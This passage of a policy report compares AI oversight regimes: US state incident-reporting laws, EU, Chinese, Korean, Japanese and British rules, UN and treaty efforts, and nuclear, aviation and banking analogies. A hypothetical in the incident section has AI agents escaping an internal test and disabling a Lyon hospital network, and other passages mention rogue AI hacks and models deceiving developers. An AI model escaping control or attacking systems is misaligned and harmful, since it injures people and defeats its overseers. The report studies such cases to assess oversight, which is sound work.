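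These are proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If the legislature enacted them, California would have stronger powers over its own developers than the AI Office has. A shutdown order could also take effect worldwide, at least for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Newsom has already signed two smaller laws. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors.

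### Washington has no general law

The US federal government has no comparable statute for AI developers. Its main reference is a voluntary risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The institute also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with developers. The government's strongest power comes from export law, which it used in June for an order against Anthropic's models, but that law doesn't require anyone to report incidents.

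In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not override those laws by itself. That would take further action by an agency or a court, so companies should assume that the state rules apply.

Congress could override state AI laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend them for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). Mills describes the proposal as covering state laws on AI development and leaving deployment and use to the states. If so, the parts of SB 53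 most at risk would include its rules on unreleased models, which go further than the EU's.

In September, Democratic U.S. senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a bill to create an AI Safety Board, with enforceable standards and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. One violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, compared with $1 million in California. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe.

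California's SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule instead of its own. New York would do the same but still require a copy of each report.

### China, South Korea, Japan and Britain

China regulated these products before the EU did. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, and in practice it needs their acceptance before launch. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works, and the provider must give them technical help.

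China's measures mainly regulate content. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit discrimination, privacy violations and material that endangers the state. A model could meet all of these requirements and still be highly capable of hacking foreign computers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control, but it is nonbinding guidance. The measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in China, which leaves a gap for unreleased models similar to the EU's.

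If a foreign service breaks China's rules, the country's internet regulator can have it blocked at the network level, a power the AI Office lacks. Leading American developers do not offer their models in mainland China, so the rules mainly affect Chinese developers. Some of these developers' models are widely used in Europe and the United States, but China's inspectors do not act on behalf of users there.

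South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's law most closely. It covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Developers of models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further conditions must assess and reduce risks, maintain a system for responding to safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate suspected breaches, enter business premises and order a company to end a breach.

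However, the maximum fine is 30 million won, which is negligible for Google, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Korea's privacy regulator, which can impose much heavier penalties, got DeepSeek to withdraw its app in 2025. The AI Basic Act alone would probably not have had the same effect.

Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 expects businesses to cooperate with government policy but imposes no penalties. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. Japanese firms that value good relations with ministries may follow that advice, but an American developer in a dispute with those ministries has less reason to do so.

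Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. In 2024 the government promised legislation for the most powerful models, but the institute tests them under agreements with their developers. It belongs to an international network of such institutes, but membership gives it no additional rights over developers.

### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose Firm B, a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $10 billion, sells a model trained with 3×10^26 operations. The firm has customers in every American state, the EU, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Kenya, and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. On Monday, 1 February 2027, agents running on the model escape from an internal test and disable the network of a hospital in Lyon. One patient is seriously injured, and others are still in danger. Firm B knows all this by 9 a.m.

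It would then have the following deadlines:

| Latest time | Recipient | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m. | An appropriate authority, such as the police | All three state laws, because people are in imminent danger |
| Wednesday 3 February | EU AI Office | Code of Practice, if the damage to critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible |
| Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m. | New York's financial regulator; Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | State laws, 72 hours |
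| Saturday 6 February | EU AI Office | Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Tuesday 16 February | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53, 15 days |
| No fixed deadline | South Korea's science ministry | The AI Basic Act requires an incident response system but sets no deadline for a report |
| No duty under an AI law | Britain, Japan, Kenya | No applicable reporting rule |

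California, Firm B's home state, would receive the full report last, almost two weeks after New York. It might learn sooner from the 24-hour warning, but the law requires only that the warning go to an authority with jurisdiction that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". Here that could reasonably mean the French police, although the legislators probably had American police in mind.

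The EU's rows depend partly on the Code, because the AI Act itself only requires reporting "without undue delay". A company that hadn't signed the Code could argue that a week was reasonable. If personal data leaked, the hospital would separately have 72 hours to notify the French data protection authority.

The reporting periods also start at different points. California counts from the day a company discovers a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois count from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If Firm B had strong suspicions on Monday and then spent five weeks confirming them, it could argue in California that the 15 days had only just begun, but that argument would fail in New York.

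All three states ask for reports that give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Firm B could probably comply in a page, without logs or an explanation of the cause.

If the company sent nothing, a single missed report in each state could cost it $3 million in total. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, a hundred times as much, even though the company's staff and servers are in California.

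The states count a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the event meets another strict test, such as $1 billion in damage or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier, tougher bill. In the Lyon case, Firm B might not have to report to the states if the hospital had restored its systems from backups before anyone was harmed, though the Code's five-day deadline could still apply.

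The location of the victims makes little difference under the state laws. New York's law requires only that the model has a link to the state, and none of the three definitions of a critical safety incident mentions where the harm occurs. If the hospital were in Nairobi, Firm B would still have to tell New York within 72 hours, but it would have no matching duty to tell Kenya.

### What regulators may tell each other

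The New York office may send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities", but the act doesn't require it to. The act does not define that phrase, which could plausibly include the European Commission or a Kenyan ministry, especially since the office is supposed to consider the need to coordinate with other agencies.

California's law is narrower, allowing the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services to send reports only to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Illinois has almost the same list. Neither list includes foreign regulators, and officials would probably hesitate to share a confidential report without clear permission. Officials must also "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, even when they share within the United States. A foreign government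 can't get the reports through a public records request, because all three states exempt them.

California could still send a report to the US federal government, which could then decide whether to share it with the EU or other governments. If the report contains technical details of a dangerous capability, sharing it with a foreign official could also require an export licence.

In the other direction, Article 78 of the AI Act would let the Commission share its file on Firm B only where necessary and after agreeing a confidentiality arrangement with New York's financial regulator. American states often sign non-binding memoranda with foreign governments, but the US Constitution restricts their power to make binding agreements without Congress's consent. The Commission's lawyers may not accept a confidentiality promise that can't be enforced.

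There are good reasons for these limits. A report on how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and a company that expects leaks will write less. But the limits are a bigger obstacle in AI than in many other fields, because the knowledge is so scattered that no single body could easily put a whole case together. For example, the AI Office may hold an unredacted Model Report, Britain's institute may have better test results, and California may have staff emails obtained by subpoena.

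The developer can remove much of the difficulty by consenting to let regulators share its information. Companies planning a merger routinely sign waivers so that competition authorities in Brussels and Washington can discuss their files. Firm B could do the same, or send every regulator the same report. Merging companies have a strong reason to agree because they want quick approval, but a developer under investigation in three places may prefer that the investigators not share information.

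Countries outside these arrangements will mostly have to rely on public summaries. California must publish annual incident reports from January 2027 and New York from 2028, while Illinois must publish its first by 2029. The reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so officials in Kenya might learn that a model had injured a hospital patient abroad, but not which model or how.

### Guidance from ASEAN and the African Union

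Other regional organisations have not created anything like the AI Office. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024 and later added advice on generative AI. The guide is voluntary for companies and governments. It recommends, for example, that companies assess risks and decide how much human involvement a system needs. The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy*, also from 2024, urges member states to pass laws, train specialists and build up their own data and computing power.

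Neither document gives anyone the right to question a developer. If Firm B ignored the ASEAN guide in Jakarta, the Indonesian government would have to rely on national laws on data, consumer protection or cybercrime.

This guidance has some value for a government writing its first AI law with a handful of officials. It could also make later cooperation easier, because neighbours that use the same terms can compare incidents. But a regional supervisor would need member states to hand over powers, as the EU's members did under treaties that took decades to develop. Even the African Union's less ambitious convention on cybersecurity and data protection, adopted in 2014, did not enter into force until 2023.

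### Did legislators copy the EU?

American states that regulate the most advanced models have mostly copied California's law. New York adopted its text, Illinois modeled its own law on both, and all three laws have the same threshold and revenue limit and almost identical definitions. This was partly Governor Newsom's intention. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his signing statement, which presents the law as a way to shape AI policies "beyond our borders".

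SB 53 has much in common with the EU's Code of Practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds that they agree on risk assessment, risk mitigation and public disclosure, and that nearly all require companies to protect their models. They differ more on which models and risks to cover.

The similarities between SB 53 and the Code are weak evidence of copying, because California legislators and the experts who drafted the Code could each have started from what companies were already doing. According to SB 53's findings, major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, which had become industry best practice. The timing is also weak evidence. The Code came out in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, but the bill followed years of separate debate in California.

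South Korea offers the strongest evidence of European influence. Its law requires local representatives, sets special rules for high-impact systems and covers foreign companies, all much as the AI Act does. But it omits the large fines that put pressure on companies to comply with the European version. Japan considered the same model and took the opposite approach. China had its own rules a year before the AI Act became law. Legislators seem to have borrowed the EU's ideas about companies' obligations more readily than its enforcement powers.

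### Do overlapping laws cover the world?

Formal copying is arguably unnecessary if enough laws overlap. A leading American model sold worldwide comes under the AI Act, three state laws and Korea's AI Basic Act. A Chinese chatbot must pass an assessment in China and, if its provider offers it in Europe, meet the EU's rules. On its face, California's SB 53 applies to any developer above its thresholds, including Chinese ones, though the state could enforce it only against developers with some business or property in the United States. Together, these laws reach nearly every company that could train a frontier model.

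The regimes overlap mostly in the paperwork they require. Several authorities will receive Firm B's incident report, but only the EU has a clear right to test its model and order it off a market. If the AI Office doesn't use those powers, no other regime in the table can easily act in its place.

The laws also share some gaps. None of the three state laws covers a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, no matter how dangerous better algorithms have made it. The EU's and China's rules may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. None of these laws can control copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded the files. Another law with the same thresholds would not close any of these gaps.

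Each regime protects its own public first. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders, but most governments have no law that requires them. Kenya could require any company that sells a model there to give the government any incident report it files in New York or Brussels. Firm B could comply with almost no extra work, but Kenya would still have no way to check whether the report was true.

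## United Nations, treaty and summit efforts on AI

In September 2026 Kenya's president, William Ruto, and 21 other leaders asked for international help checking AI developers' claims about their models. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, but no American or Chinese leader signed. Two days later the heads of major AI companies made a similar plea to the UN. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole".

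Governments had started at least half a dozen international efforts on AI by then. Most existing efforts neither regulate developers directly, as the AI Office does, nor oblige states to regulate them.

### The UN's panel and its annual meeting

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gathers evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss it. No country opposed the resolution that created them.

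The UN panel has 40 members from all regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Although the two panels have similar names, only the EU's can send alerts to a regulator with legal powers. The UN panel depends on what developers choose to publish.

The panel presented its first report in July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel found that the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. It also found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would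 politicise the evidence. That is a sensible way to keep the trust of governments that disagree, but it leaves a ministry with few AI specialists to work out its own policy.

Delegations from 163 countries came to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw views converging:

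- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A co-chairs' summary records what two diplomats heard, so it binds no state. The meeting still had some value. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never been in any discussion on AI before, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. But the meeting's future is uncertain. Tanner and colleagues note that the panel has a three-year mandate, while the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

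### A treaty that binds governments

The Council of Europe wrote the only treaty devoted to AI in general, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Ten parties, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, signed the treaty on the first day, 5 September 2024, according to Irish Tech News. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026.

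A state must ratify the treaty, not just sign it, to be committed to carrying it out. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* enters into force at least three months after its fifth ratification, and three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 but does not count towards the three because it is not a member. In June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* gave no date of entry into force for the EU and listed Canada, Japan, Israel and Iceland as signatories that had not ratified. The treaty was therefore not in force in mid-June, and if the fifth ratification came after the end of August, it would not enter into force until 2027.

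Even in force, the convention would require little of AI developers. Under Article 3, a public body that uses AI, such as a tax office choosing whom to audit, must follow the treaty's principles, as must a company that runs the software on its behalf. For other private companies, each state must "address" the risks, but it may do so either by applying the principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". A government could argue that voluntary guidelines are an appropriate measure.

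The convention also does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception is broader than the AI Act's, and it could plausibly cover an agent that escapes from a test and copies people's medical records. However, the state where the developer is based would have to be a party to the convention, and that state would decide how to respond. The convention provides for regular reports by governments and a conference to discuss them, but not for inspectors or fines.

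Ratification changes little for the EU, since the AI Act already goes further than the treaty on general-purpose models. The treaty would matter more in a country like Georgia or Moldova if it prompted the government to write its first AI law.

### Shared tests and voluntary reports

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. A network of these institutes has ten members, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Kenya. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph writes that the network is developing shared approaches to testing methods and documentation.

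This work helps institutes interpret conflicting results. If the British institute finds a model safe in English and the Japanese institute finds it unsafe in Japanese, the difference could lie in the model or in the tests, and the institutes can find out which only if they test in the same way. But membership brings no new access to models. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, the network used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that anyone could download. For a model like Claude Mythos, Kenya's officials would still need the developer's consent, or a colleague abroad who was free to share results.

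The G7, a group of seven large democracies, instead asks companies to report on their own practices. In 2023 it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through what it called the Hiroshima process. The OECD now runs a reporting framework in which companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, protect their models and divide responsibilities, and it publishes their answers. Buyers can use these to compare companies, but the OECD cannot inspect the companies. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues point out that when the leaders met the following month at Évian in France, with the heads of several AI companies at lunch, none of their nine declarations mentioned the framework.

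A third kind of voluntary effort came out of the AI summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu all signed. Two years later, an American developer reported that an open-weight model from Zhipu could build cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Zhipu may have assessed the model and judged the risk acceptable, but the Seoul commitments gave no foreign government a right to see any such assessment.

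### What the signatories of the Paris Call promised

French President Emmanuel Macron presented the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, which had six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. Two weeks later, Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Neither published list included the United States, China, Google or Meta.

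In the most substantial promise, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, "including during training and internal use". The AI Act's reach is most doubtful at those stages, so OpenAI and Anthropic have promised something the Commission might not be able to demand. But each company decides when to use the mechanism, and the text gives no government the right to order its use.

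The other promises come with more conditions. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders little access today could read this as permission to continue. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds nothing in a country whose authorities have set or recognised none. They see value in sharing information about incidents and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

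Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth. That criticism seems right, though the declaration could still have some legal use. Many countries prohibit companies from misleading the public. If a developer that signed had no working way to stop a model, its signature might help a consumer authority or an attorney general show that the developer had made a false claim.

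Verification seems to have been a sensitive point in the drafting. The version on the Canadian government's website lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas for immediate results. The French and Dutch governments published a version that adds "verification", but neither version specifies who would carry it out.

### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 and signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. They got slightly further when Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements that each government then published:

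| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |

The names differ only because Trump dislikes the term "AI". The two accounts match on substance, which is unusual, but they contain very little of it. Neither statement defines an incident or obliges either government to report one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

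The two governments gave different accounts after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

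Even a bare channel could be valuable when the source of an AI attack is unclear. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could not tell for days whose models had attacked it. If a Chinese electricity company were in that position, officials in Beijing might suspect the American government and consider retaliating. A call from Washington explaining that a company had lost control of its agents, and that engineers were stopping them, could prevent a serious mistake. However, this would work only if the developer had told Washington, which federal law does not generally require. The channel also gives other countries no direct benefit, since nobody would have to notify Kenya's government if the same agents attacked an electricity company there.

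### Guterres asks for a framework within a year

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, Secretary-General Guterres called on UN members to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this themselves. Guterres wanted it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build these systems, as it already does for makers of aircraft and medicines (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

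A UN Secretary-General can propose a framework but cannot make states negotiate one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The timetable also looks optimistic. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create the scientific panel and the dialogue, then took eleven months to settle how these would work, even though neither has any power over a state or a company. The EU already had a parliament, a court and 27 members that had agreed to make laws together, and it still took more than five years to go from proposing the AI Act to having enforcement powers over model providers. A voluntary framework by November 2027 is conceivable, but one with inspectors is much less likely.

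The summit's own declaration had more modest aims, asking governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that several countries could share.

### The efforts against the five abilities

The table compares the efforts by the same five abilities as before. A dash means that an effort provides nothing of the kind.

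| Effort | Be told | See documents | Test the model | Order a change | Punish refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | — | — | — | — | — |
| UN Global Dialogue | — | — | — | — | — |
| Council of Europe convention | Governments report on how they apply it | — | — | Left to each state | Left to each state |
| Network of institutes | — | — | Joint tests, using access that members already have | — | — |
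| Hiroshima framework | — | Companies' voluntary answers | — | — | — |
| Seoul commitments | — | Companies' published safety frameworks | — | Companies promise to stop by themselves | — |
| Paris Call | Signatories favour sharing, with no duty | Companies promise to disclose capabilities and known risks | "Where appropriate" | Companies promise to be able to shut down | — |
| US–China channel | Either government may warn the other | — | — | — | — |
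| Guterres's framework (a proposal) | More openness about incidents | Basic transparency | Independent evaluation | Not specified | Not specified |

At the Bridgetown summit, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, to imagine that a leading developer's AI agent had broken into a Barbadian bank. Mottley agreed that the developer should pay for the damage, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to block the company's models in the country. She said that, as a condition of sale, a buyer had to be "capable of saying, that's it. No more".

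None of the efforts would give Barbados either of these things. It is not in the network of institutes and was not on the published lists for the Paris Call. If the developer had signed the Call, it would have agreed that sharing information on serious incidents was valuable, but not that it had to share any with Barbados. Governments that signed recognised a need for clear rules on who pays for large-scale damage, including across borders, but did not write them. The scientific panel could discuss the attack in its next report.

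A contract could include Mottley's kill switch without any treaty. The switch would be a sensible protection if the bank's own AI assistant began to misbehave, but it would not have stopped the attack in the question, because the agent would be running on the developer's servers abroad and could attack even if no one in Barbados were a customer.

### Why states have not agreed to more

The United States objects to a global authority on AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In the administration's view, an international bureaucracy would slow a technology that brings growth and security, and would give other governments a say over American companies. In Geneva the following July, the US representative spoke about adoption, economic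 growth and protecting liberty. The administration's domestic policy is similar. Its June executive order rules out mandatory licensing for new models, and Trump's September agreement with AI executives relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The June order against Anthropic's models shows that Washington is willing to control AI but objects to sharing that control. This position is coherent for the country with most of the leading developers, since a global inspector would mostly be inspecting companies in California. Washington also prefers groups that it leads. Its Pax Silica initiative, which tries to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June, including the EU. Tanner and colleagues report that many of them wanted reassurance after the Fable 5 shutdown that they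 would keep access to American models.

**China** says that AI governance should run through the UN, where every country has a seat, and not through groups of rich countries. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, which would help other countries develop their own AI. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

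This position appeals to countries that feel shut out, and China's free open-weight models give it some substance. But the new organisation would promote cooperation and has no stated role in inspecting developers. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the organisation had no Western and few African participants, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments. China also gives up little by supporting the UN as long as no UN body can examine a Chinese laboratory, and it has not yet had to decide whether it would allow one to do so.

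**The EU** supports nearly every international effort while insisting on its own law. Its representative in Geneva called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Von der Leyen signed the September call for an international institution, and the EU ratified the Council of Europe's treaty. A global authority could give the EU the powers it most lacks, such as the right to test a model in California before release. But a global standard weaker than the AI Act would give companies and the US government a new argument for relaxing the Act. The Commission therefore has good reason to insist that international rules supplement European ones rather than replace them.

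**Countries without leading developers** mostly want a say in the rules and the means to use AI themselves. Mottley said small states often get no chance to comment on rules that affect them. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by an organisation of developing countries, asks for financing and measurable progress on commitments governments have already made. The consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

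The demand for chips and training matters for safety because a right to test a model is of little use to a government with no one to run the test. The UN panel has found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Developers in San Francisco may never notice these problems, so local testers would add something that no foreign institute provides. But rich countries can meet the demand for chips and training without giving anyone power over a developer.

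These positions leave little room for a binding agreement. Those of the United States and China matter most because the two countries together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty among all the other countries would have direct authority over about a tenth of it. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary doubted that the UN could achieve much without US–China cooperation on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. They agreed that any multilateral forum would be more likely to make progress if the United States took part.

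In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French president Macron argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles, which would let the other countries use their position as customers. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, could not impose such a condition alone, because losing its market would hardly affect a developer. The 20 countries whose leaders signed the September call include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Türkiye and South Africa, and few companies would give up all of them. The countries would first have to turn the principles into requirements that a court could apply, and risk retaliatory American tariffs. They would still have no hold over a developer that kept its most dangerous model for its own use.

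## Global oversight of nuclear material, aviation and banking, and proposals to copy it for AI

Governments have supervised nuclear energy, aviation and banking across borders for decades. None of these fields has a world regulator that can fine a company, and each relies on national governments in a different way. Most proposals for global oversight of AI copy one of these three systems.

### Nuclear inspectors

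The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave it most of this work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the treaty's bargain: states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the states that had them promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology. The checks, called safeguards, work in five steps:

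1. A state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency.
2. It declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of what enters and leaves each site.
3. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, install seals and cameras, and compare the results with the accounts.
4. If something does not add up, the agency reports it to its board of 35 countries.
5. The board can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

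According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force with the agency in June 2025. Its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

The system worked in South Africa, which joined the treaty in 1991. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. Inspectors, helped by a government that wanted them to succeed, examined the production records, visited the sites and found no sign of missing material. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors who were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered its extent only after the Gulf War in 1991. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, but each state chooses whether to sign it.

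Iran is the clearest current failure of nuclear oversight. It has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of enough such uranium for a bomb within one month (IAEA, 2025), but by November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen (Reuters, 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*).

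The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran's ambassador replied in November that blaming Iran confused cause and effect, since the attacks had disrupted the inspections (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). UN sanctions had returned in September 2025 but had not got the inspectors back in.

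### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by a 1944 treaty, sets minimum standards for areas such as pilot licensing and aircraft maintenance. Its auditors examine whether a state has adequate laws and enough trained inspectors to supervise its own airlines, and ICAO publishes the most serious problems they find. ICAO does not license pilots or inspect airlines itself.

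Other countries then decide what to do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own assessments of how well foreign governments supervise their airlines, and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that supervision is too weak. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. So although ICAO cannot fine anyone, a government with poor inspectors risks losing its airlines' most profitable routes.

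After a 2016 audit found a significant safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and other countries donated courses. ICAO later declared the problem solved, but its approval does not oblige anyone to accept an airline, and the EU kept the ban it had imposed on Kyrgyz airlines in 2006.

The Boeing 737 MAX involved a failure in a different part of the system, aircraft certification. The FAA left much of the checking to Boeing before certifying the aircraft in 2017, and other authorities largely accepted the FAA's work. Faulty flight-control software then contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people. Audits of governments had not prevented this failure, because the United States had one of the most respected aviation regulators in the world.

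### Banking standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, formed in 1974, brings together central banks and bank regulators. Its standards have no legal force, but members promise to write them into national law, and the committee publishes reviews of whether they have. For a large international bank, the supervisor in its home country chairs a "college", a group of supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. These supervisors share information about the whole bank, but each can give orders only under its own country's law.

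The committee's greatest success was probably the increase in bank capital after the 2008 financial crisis. Capital is money from a bank's owners that can absorb losses. At large international banks, the highest-quality capital rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% in 2020. Banks mostly kept lending when the pandemic began, although governments also helped by supporting borrowers.

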